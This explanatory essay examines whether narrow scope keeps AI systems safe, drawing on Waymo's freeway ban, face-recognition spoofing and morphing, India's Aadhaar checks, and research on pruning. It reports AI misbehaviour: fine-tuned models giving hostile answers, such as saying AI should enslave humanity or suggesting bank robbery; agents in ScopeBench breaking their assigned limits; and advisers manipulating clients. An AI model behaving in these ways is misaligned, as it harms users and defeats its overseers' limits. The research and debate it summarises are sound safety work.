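Waymo's safety record is good. In September it announced that its cars had been in 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 82% (Slashdot, *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%*, 2026). That implies about 185 crashes, compared with 1,026 for human drivers. Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*, gives the distance as 271 million miles and cautions that the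 result depends on the method of comparison.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, also found a large difference. Over about 50 million miles, it counted 1.28 Waymo crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, which is 68% fewer (TechSpot, *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, 2026). The percentages differ partly because the two studies count different crashes. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, objects that data on driverless cars are much harder to sort through than those on human drivers. That weakens confidence in the exact figures, but the difference is threefold, so they could be off by a good deal and Waymo would still have fewer crashes.

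On 11 November 2026, California's DMV removed freeways from Waymo's permit, citing "recurring incursions by its vehicles into active construction zones", which had continued despite earlier corrections and restrictions (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026). On 5 November, three Waymo cars had driven into an active construction closure on Route 101 south of San Francisco (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). In another incident, a driver filmed a Waymo trying to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic on Interstate 280.

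Waymo replied that nobody had been hurt at the construction site and no car had hit anything. It then stopped driving on freeways in its other markets too. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the company had now halted freeway rides in California over safety twice in 2026.

The cars were allowed on the road. A map can keep a car off a freeway, but it can't show a closure that workers set up an hour ago unless somebody reports it. The car has to recognize the cones and signs and treat them as limits on where it can drive. Otherwise, it keeps driving as if the road still met the conditions its engineers planned for.

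The DMV could have barred Waymo only from construction zones, but the cars had already failed to recognize some of those. A ban on all freeways is much broader than the known problem, but a car can obey it by following its map, and an inspector can easily check that it does. However, cars that avoid freeways spend longer on streets with pedestrians and cyclists, and American traffic as a whole has more deaths per mile on other roads than on interstate freeways. Whether the ban makes Waymo's passengers and everyone else safer depends on how safely its cars drive on freeways compared with other roads.

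### Separating scope from testing and oversight

All these systems combine limits that somebody can check from a record with limits that need a judgement in each case.

| System | Can be checked from a record | Needs a judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Exempt system under the EU AI Act | Whether the company has registered it | Whether it materially influences decisions |
| Retinopathy test | Camera model, patient's age, diabetes diagnosis | Whether the pictures are good enough |
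| Nolla's acne prescriptions | Permitted treatments, patient's age | Whether it is acne, and how severe |
| Waymo's taxis | Permitted roads | Whether a lane is closed |

Limits of the first kind are more dependable because the AI system can't get them wrong by misreading a situation, though they can still be badly chosen. Limits of the second kind are only as good as the system or person making the judgement, and if an AI system makes it, that is another task it can get wrong.

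The good results so far don't show how much of the safety comes from either kind. The retinopathy trial tested the software only on the patients and camera it was meant for. Waymo's comparison with human drivers in the areas it serves is some evidence that its cars drive better than people there, but not that confining the cars to those areas improves their driving. In both cases, the company chose the scope partly because its system had tested well within it.

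To isolate the effect of scope, researchers would need to vary the scope while keeping the system and its oversight the same. For the retinopathy test, they could try the same software with several cameras and groups of patients, and have specialists check every answer before anyone acted on it. Utah's pilot instead keeps the list of treatments fixed while reducing physician review, so it may show how much the review matters if the software and the mix of patients don't change much between stages.

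California's freeway ban comes closer to such an experiment, because the DMV changed the permitted roads overnight while the software presumably stayed much the same at first. Researchers could compare crashes per trip before and after the ban, using trips between the same places. They would need a great many trips, because Waymo's cars are reportedly in an injury crash only about once every 1.5 million miles.

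## When does a narrow, well-specified task still go wrong?

Narrow scope alone doesn't make an AI system safe. It is hard to think of a narrower task than one-to-one face verification at a passport gate, where the software compares two pictures and decides whether they show the same person. The EU's AI Act leaves this kind of verification off its high-risk list. The matcher rarely rejects honest travellers or accepts random strangers, but the gate can fail in ways that those error rates don't measure.

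### A photograph held up to the camera

A face matcher's false match rate of one in a million comes from comparing people paired at random, so it doesn't measure the risk from a criminal who targets a particular woman's bank account. If he holds her photograph up to the camera, the matcher compares two pictures of the same woman and correctly gives them a high score. The matcher only tests whether two faces are alike, but the bank needs to know whether she is there herself.

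This is called *spoofing*. The FMR doesn't limit how often spoofing succeeds, because nobody in the test was trying to match. Grother rates pictures of fingerprints and irises as difficult to steal, but pictures of faces as easy, since people post them online and anyone can take one in the street.

Close relatives can be wrongly matched even without a forgery, as they can in a search. *Challenges for Face Recognition* (Busch, 2025) shows two sisters whom one of IDEMIA's algorithms wrongly matched. Fewer than about one in two million pairs of strangers score as high as the sisters did.

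A language model that checks invoices has the same weakness. If a fraudster copies the total from a real order onto a fake invoice, the model will correctly report that the totals match.

Developers try to stop spoofing with a second program that looks for signs of a print, a screen or a mask. In *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10*, Ngan, Grother and Hom (2023) tested 82 such programs on about 20,000 attacks and 21,000 genuine pictures. The table gives the best result for each type of attack on still pictures. NIST named only the types that several developers could detect well.

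| Attack | Attacks missed when 1% of genuine pictures are flagged | Genuine pictures flagged when 1% of attacks are missed |
|---|---|---|
| Printed photograph or screen | 0% | 0.01% |
| The same, with its edges out of view | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Flexible silicone mask | 0% | 0.03% |
| Unnamed type 7 | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Unnamed type 1 | 7% | 6.9% |
| Unnamed type 4 | 13% | 20% |

A bank that wanted to stop 99% of type 4 attacks would have to turn away a fifth of its honest customers. Different programs achieved the best results for different attacks, so a bank that bought only one would do worse overall than the results in the table. Adding together the scores of four good programs gave better results than the best single program on every type of impersonation.

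The test had only 207 pictures of silicone masks, so a program that caught them all could still have a true miss rate of up to about 1.4%. Developers could also prepare for every attack in the test, because all of them were publicly known. On the other hand, the programs received only finished pictures. A phone can also measure depth or prompt the user to turn her head, which may catch more attacks. NIST did not test those methods, or attacks that feed a digital picture into the system without using the camera. At a workshop in June 2026, the biometrics researcher Stephanie Schuckers described spoof detection as improving but "still not a solved problem".

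### One passport photograph for two people

Software can blend two people's faces into a single picture, called a *morph*. If one of them gets a passport with it, both may be able to travel on that passport. Ngan and Grother (2025), in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) MORPH 4B*, explain that a border officer is likely to see a resemblance to either person, and a face matcher is likely to score either one high enough to pass. The passport is genuine, so checking it for forgery doesn't help. In 2018 the German activist group Peng! got a passport using a blend of a member's face and that of Federica Mogherini, then the EU's foreign policy chief.

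More accurate matchers have not solved the problem. NIST's *FATE MORPH* measures how often both people match the blended picture when the threshold is set to a false match rate of one in 10,000 for ordinary strangers. Over seven years, leading developers' algorithms came to miss far fewer genuine matches but became little or no less vulnerable to morphs, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection*. Accepting genuine matches and rejecting morphs are probably conflicting aims. To recognize a traveller ten years after her photograph was taken, a matcher has to accept a face that has changed somewhat, and a blended face also differs only somewhat from hers.

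Programs that detect morphs have improved a great deal. Ngan, Grother and colleagues (2020), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 4*, found that programs examining a single picture generally missed more than 88% of morphs when they wrongly flagged 1% of genuine pictures. By August 2025, NIST reported that the best programs could detect all morphs at that false alarm rate if they had trained on examples from the software that made the morphs. When the morphs came from software they had not trained on, detection could fall to well below 40%.

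Programs that compare the suspect picture with a new photograph of the traveller are more consistent, and the best detect 72–90% of morphs made with a range of software. A border gate takes such a photograph, but a passport office that receives applications by post has only the suspect picture.

Morphs are presumably rare, so most of a detector's alarms would be false, just as most people a passport gate rejects are honest. Ngan and Grother say nobody knows how common morphs are, partly because counting them requires a way to detect them. Ngan has suggested running detectors in the background and investigating the flagged cases later.

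A passport office can do more by taking the photograph itself, so that applicants cannot submit a blended one. Ngan calls this the most effective defence, but it makes some people travel a long way and does nothing about passports already in use, many of which last ten years. A border gate also depends on how other countries take their passport photographs.

Passport offices can also use a broader, one-to-many search to make the later one-to-one check safer. Many already search old applications for people applying under two names. When someone renews a passport with a genuine picture, Ngan and Grother expect the search to return that person's earlier photographs with very high scores. They expect a morph to return one or both of the people in it, with high but noticeably lower scores. Ageing also lowers scores, so a clerk still has to investigate.

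### Pictures the designers didn't plan for

Face recognition works within what Grother calls a "capture envelope", a range of conditions that includes sharpness, lighting and the angle of the head. One example on his slides allows the head to turn or nod by five degrees and tilt sideways by eight. Poor pictures lower the scores of genuine pairs (two pictures of the same person), so a designer might expect the matcher to refuse more people outside the envelope without letting in more impostors.

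Contrary to that expectation, false matches also rose in Grother's evidence on tiny faces and turned heads. This is probably because such pictures contain too little detail to tell people apart, so the templates made from them reflect what bad pictures have in common.

*Impact of Blur and Resolution on Demographic Disparities in 1-to-Many Facial Identification* (Bhatta, Pangelinan and colleagues, 2023) tested three openly available face matchers on photographs of about 26,000 people, making the search pictures gradually more blurred or less detailed. Beyond a certain point, false positives rose sharply. Testing on clear photographs would not have shown a system's owner where that point lay.

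Morph detectors also work reliably on only a limited range of photographs. In the 2020 tests, most of them flagged nearly any printed and scanned photograph, whether or not it was a morph. Many countries accept passport applications by post and scan the photographs, so passport offices routinely handle such images.

A narrowly worded task is still broad if its inputs vary widely. "Compare two faces" includes faces in fog and faces seen from a rooftop, unless something keeps those pictures out. Grother recommends checking a picture's quality before it reaches the matcher. This works well at a passport gate, where the traveller can look at the camera again. A detective can't ask a thief to do that, so rejecting a bad picture leaves him without a lead. A quality check can also shut out the people a system is meant to serve, as it did in the Thai eye clinics where a fifth of the pictures were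 rejected.

### Families refused their food rations

India sells subsidized grain to poor families through local ration shops. To stop dealers from recording fake sales and keeping the grain, many states began to require a fingerprint check. A family member touches a reader, and the system compares her print only with the record for her Aadhaar number, India's national identity number, then returns a yes or no.

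Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2025), in *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs*, studied the introduction of an Aadhaar identity check for welfare recipients in the Indian state of Jharkhand. The government introduced the check earlier in some randomly chosen sub-districts than in others, across an area with about 15 million beneficiaries. The check alone did not reduce the amount of grain that went missing. Families who had not yet registered an Aadhaar number received about 10% less than similar families in areas without the check.

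The state then began using the electronic sales records to decide how much grain to send each shop. Much less grain went missing after that, but legitimate families also received less. Muralidharan and colleagues estimate that 1.5 to 2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost access at some point during the reforms.

In Ideas for India's *Balancing corruption and exclusion*, Jean Drèze and colleagues object that summaries of the study made it seem that an experiment had shown the fingerprint check reduced theft. They are right that the randomized comparison found no such reduction. Theft fell with the later reform, which the state did not introduce at random, so other changes could have contributed to that fall and to the losses families suffered at that stage.

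Testing the fingerprint matcher would not have revealed most of this harm. A family with no registered number has no record to match, however accurate the matcher is. Officials also sent less grain to some shops, so families there lost grain even if the matcher identified them correctly every time.

Matching errors add to the harm, and they repeatedly affect the same people. If one person in ten has fingertips too worn to read, that person fails every time and may go without grain every month. If everyone instead had an independent 10% chance of failing each scan, only one person in 1,000 would fail three times in a row. Manual workers and old people are more likely to have worn fingerprints, and they often most need the food.

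The obvious solution is another way to prove identity. Gajbhiye reports in *Latur* that a debt-relief scheme for farmers has a special procedure for elderly people and others whose fingerprints the readers can't record. In October 2026, India's social justice ministry announced that people could receive benefits from its schemes without Aadhaar (Patrika, *आधार के बिना भी मिलेगा योजना का लाभ*, 2026). But other rules are becoming stricter. From 1 October, families need a biometric check to buy subsidized cooking gas (Burt, *Aadhaar biometrics rule for subsidies effectively makes India’s digital ID mandatory*, 2026).

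These alternatives are too new for there to be good evidence of how many refusals they prevent. They help only if the shopkeeper offers them and the family has the other documents. They also give a dishonest shopkeeper a way around the fingerprint reader, so the government may have to accept a little more theft to feed everyone entitled to grain.

### A million small decisions

A one-to-one check produces fewer false matches than a search because it makes fewer comparisons. Repeating it removes that advantage. With an FMR of one in a million, these three cases all make a million comparisons between different people:

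| Use of the matcher | Comparisons | Expected false matches |
|---|---|---|
| One search of a million records for an absent person | 1 million | 1 |
| 1,000 searches of 1,000 records, each for an absent person | 1 million | 1 |
| One-to-one checks of a million impostors | 1 million | 1 |

If the comparisons are independent, each case has the same 63% chance of at least one false match. But the risk in any one decision is very different, because the single search has a 63% chance of returning a stranger, while each impostor at a gate has a one-in-a-million chance of getting through. An official deciding whether to trust a particular result needs to know the risk for that decision, and a government deciding whether to use the system nationwide also needs to know the total risk.

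If each error does similar damage, the expected harm is

number of decisions × errors per decision × harm per error

Narrow scoping mainly reduces the second number and may reduce the third. It can also increase the first, because a check that seems safe and costs little is easy to use everywhere. A bank that halves its error rate but makes ten times as many checks will have five times as many errors.

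India's identity authority counted about 2.2 billion Aadhaar authentications in August 2025, though not all of them used biometrics. If one in 1,000 had wrongly failed, that would have been about 2.2 million failures in one month. An error rate that a single shop would hardly notice can produce more work than a national complaints office can handle.

A system's owner can raise the threshold as the number of checks grows, but then the system rejects more honest people. Limiting the number of attempts has a smaller downside. An iPhone asks for a passcode after five failed attempts to match a face, which stops a thief from trying repeatedly on one phone but doesn't stop a gang from trying once on each of many phones. Owners of large systems therefore have to count errors across the whole system and have enough staff to correct them.

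### Passport photographs in a police search

A passport gate can keep doing the same narrow task while someone else puts the photographs to a new use. In Britain, the Home Office keeps the pictures people submit with their passport applications, and police forces can ask to search them with face recognition. Such searches rose from two in 2020 to 417 in 2023, according to figures published in 2025 by the campaign groups Big Brother Watch and Privacy International.

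The passport database had about 58 million pictures, compared with 16.5 million records in the national police database. At the same false match rate, a search of the passport pictures would return about 3.5 times as many false matches. It would also put millions of people who had never been arrested at risk of becoming suspects because they had a passport.

Searching the larger database also finds more culprits, because it contains more of them. Suppose half of all culprits are in the police database and 80% have a passport. If the matcher works equally well on both sets of pictures, searching the passports finds 1.6 times as many culprits but returns about 3.5 times as many false matches. The police might accept that trade-off in a murder case but not for shoplifting. A test of the passport gate would not show whether anyone had made this choice.

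The most dependable protection is to avoid creating a searchable collection. The passport's chip already holds the traveller's photograph, so a gate can compare her face with it without consulting a central database. An iPhone likewise keeps its owner's face template on the phone. But passport offices need old photographs to catch people with two identities, and can also use them to find morphed photographs, so they keep the database that the police want to search.

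A law can limit who uses the photographs, but somebody has to enforce it. A 2004 Vermont law barred the state's motor vehicle department from using biometrics to identify licence applicants. The department still adopted face recognition in 2012 and ran searches for the police. It stopped in 2017, after the American Civil Liberties Union published records of the searches, and the state's attorney general later concluded that the programme had broken the law. The ban helped end the searches, but only after five years. Regular outside audits of the search logs would probably have caught them sooner.

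### Narrow tools with harmful uses

A narrow system can still be dangerous because of the task itself. In 2022, researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals reported that a specialized drug-discovery model could also propose toxic compounds.

The researchers recommended controlling access to such models. A company can refuse suspicious customers and keep records of what the others do, which makes misuse harder while the model stays on the company's computers. The company loses that control if somebody steals the model or builds a similar one.

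## Can narrow scope keep a highly capable AI safe?

The drug-discovery model is narrow because it can propose molecules and do little else. A shop that uses a general-purpose chatbot only to answer questions about deliveries might also call its system narrow, although the underlying model can write software and discuss medicine. A software company might also call a general-purpose model narrow after training it further on the company's code.

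| System | What the narrowing restricts | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| A model that can do only one thing, such as a face matcher | The abilities inside the model | Errors and misuse within that one task |
| A general-purpose model deployed for one task, such as the delivery chatbot | The requests it should accept, and the data and tools it can reach | Everything else the model can do, if the limits fail |
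| A general-purpose model trained further on one task | Nothing directly, though some behaviour becomes more likely | Most of its old abilities, and perhaps changes that nobody intended |

Developers call this further training *fine-tuning*. It adjusts a model's parameters using examples of the task, but it isn't meant to remove abilities the model already had.

A stolen face matcher is still only a face matcher, but someone who steals the model behind the delivery chatbot gets a general-purpose model, because the shop's limits were in the instructions and software around it. A model that can do only one thing therefore gives the most dependable protection, if developers can build one that does its job well.

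### Learning one skill by itself

Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) point out in *On the creation of narrow AI* that the best AI systems in any one field also tend to be competent in most others. They looked for possible reasons in how neural networks learn.

One experiment used an artificial task. Each input was a row of 64 ones and zeros with four switches in front. Each switch stood for a fixed set of four positions in the row, which the network had to learn. When one switch was on, the network had to determine whether that switch's four positions held an odd or even number of ones. When all four were on, it had to do this for all sixteen positions together.

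Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks on a mixture of the four small problems and the large one, and 27 of them learned the large problem. None of the 40 networks trained on the large problem alone learned it, even after two billion examples. The networks trained on the mixture saw at most 400 million examples of the large problem, which made up a fifth of their training data.

The number of possible choices suggests why. There are about 635,000 ways to choose four positions out of 64, but about 490 trillion ways to choose sixteen. A guess that includes fifteen of the right sixteen positions does no better than chance, so a network gets no signal that it is close. A network that has learned the four small problems only needs to combine their answers.

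The result shows that a narrow skill can require broader training, but it doesn't show how often this happens outside such puzzles. Michaud and colleagues call their task "fairly contrived" and note that self-driving cars don't need to learn from a large body of text. Face-matching systems don't need to either. The obstacle is more likely to matter for skills built from many simpler ones, such as proving theorems or advising a company.

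### Removing everything else

A developer could instead train a general model and then *prune* it, which means deleting parts of the network, such as individual neurons, and usually retraining what remains. Pruning would work perfectly if each skill had its own neurons.

In the artificial task, skills often shared neurons. Michaud and colleagues trained networks on two large problems, then pruned them to keep only the skill needed for one. They could often recover part of the unwanted skill with a little retraining, though this varied with the random numbers each network started from. When they trained the networks further with a penalty that pushed whole groups of connections towards zero, the unwanted skill disappeared, and they couldn't recover it at any level of pruning.

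They also pruned Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, to specialize it in Python code. With the same amount of training data, this produced a better small model than training one from scratch or to imitate a larger model. But once the pruned models were retrained, deleting neurons at random worked about as well as deleting those that seemed least important for Python. If the model's Python skills had been located in a distinct set of neurons, random deletion should have done more damage.

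Michaud and colleagues used a simple pruning method, and a better one might separate skills more cleanly. They also didn't test what else their pruned language models could do. A pruned model that still writes good Python may have kept the abilities a developer most wanted to remove. To find out, testers would have to look for those abilities and try to train them back in. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) still lists durable removal of dangerous knowledge as a research priority for models that anyone can download.

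### When training on one task changes the others

Companies that want a specialist model usually fine-tune a general one. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues showed that fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour far outside the task. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for Python code and the assistant supplied code with an undisclosed security flaw. Nature published the study in January 2026.

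The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, according to Nature Asia. It also gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a set of questions unrelated to programming, while the original model gave none. When asked for philosophical reflections, for example, it wrote that AI should enslave humanity. Betley and colleagues called the effect *emergent misalignment*. A model is "misaligned" when its behaviour conflicts with what its developers and users want.

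They also ran a version in which the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The fine-tuned model behaved normally on unrelated questions. Since the assistant's code was insecure in both versions, the model must have learned something else from the first set, perhaps that the assistant was willing to harm its users.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, repeated the experiment at OpenAI and extended it to bad advice on health, law, money and other subjects. After training on wrong advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank. Training on correct advice in the same subjects had no such effect, so narrow training is not harmful in itself. But a bad habit learned in one task can spread to others, and a company could teach one by accident if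 enough of its training examples are wrong.

### Competing explanations

Wang and colleagues looked for the cause inside the model using a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into a large number of features, many of which a person can interpret. One feature, which they linked to a "toxic persona", was active in all the misaligned models they examined. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models behave better. On this account, the training examples strengthen a kind of character the model had already learned to imitate.

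In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models. Strengthening a single feature made a well-behaved model give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. The researchers also searched a million web documents for text connected with these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

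Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute that a model switches to an evil character. They measured the distance between each test question and the training examples in the original model's internal representation. The fine-tuned model tended to behave worse on closer questions, with an average rank correlation between distance and misbehaviour of −0.73. Changing the format of the training examples, for instance from advice to code, cut misaligned answers by 52.5% on average. In one test, an adjustment derived from a model trained on insecure code made a model trained on bad medical advice behave worse, when it should have helped.

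These results are evidence against a single "evil" setting shared by all such models. They are still compatible with Wang's finding that certain features can cause the behaviour, because different training data may strengthen different features. For a developer, the effect of distance is mildly reassuring, since a model fine-tuned on code is less likely to change on questions that it represents very differently from that code. But the change is then uneven, so a few standard test questions may miss it.

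### How common is the effect?

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets that can cause emergent misalignment. They then measured eight kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and discrimination, on questions outside the subject of the training data. If a model misbehaved at a rate r before fine-tuning and r′ afterwards, its score was

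(r′ − r) / (1 − r)

A model whose rate of bad behaviour rose from 60% to 80% would score 0.5, because it lost half of its good behaviour. Average scores ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relation to model size. Models trained on good answers to the same prompts scored near zero, so fine-tuning alone doesn't explain the increases.

The models trained on insecure code did not show the best-known version of the effect on the eight questions that first revealed it in the original study. Their average misalignment rate on those questions was 0.00, although their discrimination score rose by 0.18.

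Domingues and colleagues trained each model only once on each dataset, so chance could have affected individual results. Ministral lost nearly seven percentage points on capability tests, so some of its bad answers may have come from incompetence. The near-zero score for Qwen3.8-27B may be due to its unusual design, because their training method left much of the model untouched.

Other experiments suggest that small details of the training data matter a lot. Wang and colleagues reversed the effect of insecure code with only 200 good examples. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a similarly quick recovery depended largely on the length of the training responses. After the researchers evened out the lengths, they could repeatedly make the models misaligned and then well behaved again. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different training schedules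 but found no run in which the model learned the narrow task equally well and behaved better elsewhere.

A remedy can also hide the problem. Domingues and colleagues describe earlier work in which treated models passed the usual tests but still misbehaved when a prompt contained certain cues. A company that fine-tunes a model for one job therefore can't check the model's safety by testing it only on that job or only on a standard list of other questions.

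### Staying within an assigned task

Deploying a general-purpose model for one task avoids the side effects of fine-tuning, but the model then has to stay within limits that it is able to break. *ScopeBench* (2026) tested whether AI agents do this on 30 web tasks, each with and without limits on what the agent was allowed to do. The agents were under pressure to reach a goal, which gave them a reason to break the limits.

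Automatic checks found violations in 4.4% to 32.2% of the runs with limits, depending on the model. A judge with access to the full record of each run found 331 more violations, which raised the range to 13.3–65.6%. Even at the lowest rate, 13.3%, an agent would have a 76% chance of at least one violation across ten such tasks, if violations were independent.

The benchmark is a pilot and covers only web tasks. Agents doing ordinary work, where the limits rarely get in the way, should break them less often. The judge may also have counted some acceptable actions as violations. Still, the differences between models were large, and an agent's ability to complete tasks did not reliably predict whether it kept to its limits, so a company that buys the most capable agent for a narrow job can't assume it will also be the best at staying within them.

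Software around the model can enforce some limits without relying on the model to follow instructions. If a shop tells its delivery chatbot not to issue refunds but connects it to the payment system, a customer may still talk it into issuing one. Without that connection, the chatbot can't issue a refund whatever the customer writes. Security engineers call this *least privilege*, which means giving each part of a system only the access it needs. It is the first of ten principles for managing AI agents in the report by Casper and Mindermann.

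Least privilege is harder to apply when the job needs wide access. An agent that repairs a company's software needs permission to change files, which also lets it change the wrong ones. A chatbot without tools can still give a customer bad medical advice. Restricting permissions limits the damage in both cases, but it can't replace good judgement in using the access that remains.

### The case for building narrow systems

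Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, gives perhaps the most ambitious argument for narrow systems, because he expects them to provide everything people might want from a general one. He argues that if AI can take over any human task, it can take over the tasks that make up AI research. A collection of AI services could then include one that develops new services, and could eventually cover every task that a general agent could perform. Each service could still take a request, return a result and stop. People would therefore have little reason to build a single powerful agent with lasting goals, or to accept the risks of one.

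Drexler's main example is translation. An excellent AI translator needs to know a lot about history, chemistry and human psychology, but its only job is to turn one text into another. He argues that training it to do this well and efficiently would direct all that knowledge to translation. A developer could also keep development separate from the finished product, so the translator couldn't modify itself and testers could examine a stable version before release.

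Drexler based this argument on how software engineers work and on the AI products of the time, such as separate services for translation, speech and image recognition. He had no experiment showing that a highly capable service stays within its task. The market has developed only partly as he expected. Casper and Mindermann report that companies released many more AI agents in 2025 and gave them more autonomy. Drexler's model allows for agents with bounded tasks, but companies now often use one general-purpose model for jobs that he pictured separate services doing.

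The physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, argues in his political essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that AI is most dangerous when it combines high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence. A system with all three could replace people in most work and might escape their control. Aguirre argues that systems with only one or two could still deliver most of the benefits, including medical advances. For instance, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins can be highly intelligent without being general or autonomous.

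He therefore proposes that governments stop companies from building systems with all three properties. Governments would limit the computing power companies may use to train and run a model, which is possible because training the largest models takes many specialized chips. Developers of systems with all three properties would also face strict liability, so they would have to pay for harm even if they had taken reasonable care.

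Aguirre's case depends on forecasts about systems that don't yet exist, and on a judgement that people would gain enough from narrower systems. He also proposes a limit on computing power, which is an indirect measure of danger. As developers find more efficient methods, models within the limit can become more capable, so governments would have to lower it over time.

*A Case for Specialisation in Non-Human Entities* (El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine, 2025) relies more on security and engineering. It calls a system general if outside users can ask it to do many tasks, however complicated it is inside. It first argues that the usual objections to specialization don't apply to software. For example, repeating one small task all day harms a factory worker, but a program doesn't get bored.

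They argue that a small model trained on carefully chosen data avoids some of the security risks of a general model. General models need huge and varied data, much of it from the web, and the more varied the data, the harder it is to find private information or examples planted by an attacker. Models with more parameters are harder to protect from both problems, and models that accept longer inputs give attackers more room to manipulate them.

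Their engineering argument is that people can study, test and replace a specialized part separately from the rest of a system. SHA-256, a function that turns any file into a short digital fingerprint, does one precisely defined thing. Experts have examined it for decades, and programmers use it inside many larger systems. If one part of such a system fails, limits on what that part can access can contain the damage.

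El-Mhamdi and colleagues support these points with theory, established engineering practice and history, but not with a direct comparison of a specialized and a general AI doing the same job. They also discuss evidence on the other side, a statistical result called Stein's paradox. It shows that someone estimating three or more quantities can reduce the total expected error by using all the data together, even when the quantities are unrelated. They reply that this ignores the computation required and assumes that all the data are safe to learn from. Their reply is fair about security, but in making it they concede that a general model may be more accurate when its data are clean.

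### Tasks that need more than they seem to

Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who oppose building superhuman AI in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), argue that some tasks, such as talking to people, only sound narrow. Within a few minutes, a customer may mention a lawsuit, a rash and a quarrel with her brother. A system that always replies sensibly has to understand all three, as well as what she wants and how she might react, so limiting it to conversation does little to limit the abilities it needs.

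The objection applies to any definition of narrowness that counts functions, because a chatbot has only one function, taking text and returning text. El-Mhamdi and colleagues can answer that they also want a system's task to be well specified, and nobody has specified what counts as a good reply to every possible message. But they admit that translation and drafting emails are also extremely hard to specify, so strictly requiring well-specified tasks would exclude much of what people use AI for.

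For such tasks, they propose specifying how people decide what the system should do. They compare this with criminal justice, where no law can state the right punishment for every case, but a constitution can state who makes the laws and how to change them. Such rules could settle disputes about a chatbot's purpose, but they wouldn't reduce the abilities it needs, and those abilities are what worry Soares and Yudkowsky.

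Drexler agrees that a narrow job can require broad knowledge, as his translator shows, but he thinks a system with any amount of knowledge can still have a limited goal, such as finishing the current translation. Soares and Yudkowsky, by contrast, think that training a very capable system is likely to give it drives that its developers neither chose nor know how to detect.

Drexler expects training for a task to focus a system on that task, but the emergent misalignment experiments showed that training on one task can also change how a model behaves on others. This weakens his argument for systems made by fine-tuning a general model. It doesn't establish the opposite view, because giving hostile answers to odd questions is very different from pursuing a sustained plan. The effect was also large in some models and almost absent in others, which wouldn't be expected if it were an unavoidable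 result of training.

### Competition from systems that act

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, objects in the essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that companies that limit their AI to giving advice would lose business to those that don't. A system that only gives advice has to wait for a person to read it and act on it, so a competitor's system that acts directly will be faster and cheaper. Branwen also argues that acting makes a system more intelligent, because it can choose what to try next and learn from the result.

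The success of coding agents, which can test their programs and repair their mistakes, fits the second point well. Casper and Mindermann give some support to both sides on the commercial question. The rapid spread of agents suggests that customers want systems that act, but doubts about reliability and security are slowing their adoption. A company that can show its system stays within limits may therefore win customers.

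Drexler replies that human control need not slow research much, because people can set goals and monitor the process without delaying it or taking part in each step. He makes this claim for basic AI research, though, and expects systems that affect the world directly to need much more human involvement. Branwen's argument about speed matters most for those systems.

Advice can also be dangerous if a system learns to manipulate the person receiving it. To avoid this, Drexler proposes rewarding the system for the value of its plan if the client follows it. Suppose that value is v, the plan is worth nothing if he doesn't follow it, and he follows it with probability p. A system trained to get results will maximize p × v, and can raise p by flattering the client or hiding risks. If developers instead reward it only for v, it gains nothing by persuading him.

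For example, a plan worth 100 that the client accepts 40% of the time has an expected value of 40. A plan worth 60, presented so attractively that the client accepts it 90% of the time, has an expected value of 54. The system trained for results recommends the plan worth 60, while the other system recommends the plan worth 100. Drexler admits that competition may still favour the persuasive system, because clients might like it more.

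Aguirre sees competitive pressure as a reason to pass laws, since no company can safely hold back alone. Such laws would have to cover enough countries that companies couldn't avoid them by moving. El-Mhamdi and colleagues appeal to David Ricardo's theory of comparative advantage, in which a less productive country still gains by specializing in what it does relatively well. But this depends on the more productive country having limited workers and time. If a company can cheaply run another copy of a general model, it has less need to leave any job to a specialist.

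### Narrow systems working together

A buyer could connect one system that plans, another that writes software, a third that sends emails and a fourth that makes payments. Together they might be able to run a business, though none of them could alone. An inspector who examined each system separately could approve all four and miss this. Under a rule like Aguirre's, the inspector would have to judge the combination, which may exist only on the buyer's computers.

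Drexler expects general ability to come from combining services, so he can't treat their combination as an accident. He warns that connected services could develop unintended agent-like behaviour, and he sees "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents. He also worries that people may deliberately build systems with open-ended goals, such as making as much money as possible.

The combination has some advantages over a single general model. Engineers can inspect what passes between the parts, limit each part's access and replace a faulty one. El-Mhamdi and colleagues point out that even a part with little access can do harm if the next part acts on its output without checking it. For example, a planner that can't spend money can do harm once somebody connects it to a system that pays whatever the planner requests. Safety therefore depends on the person who assembles the parts,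 who may find the checks slow and leave them out.

### Where the evidence from biometrics applies

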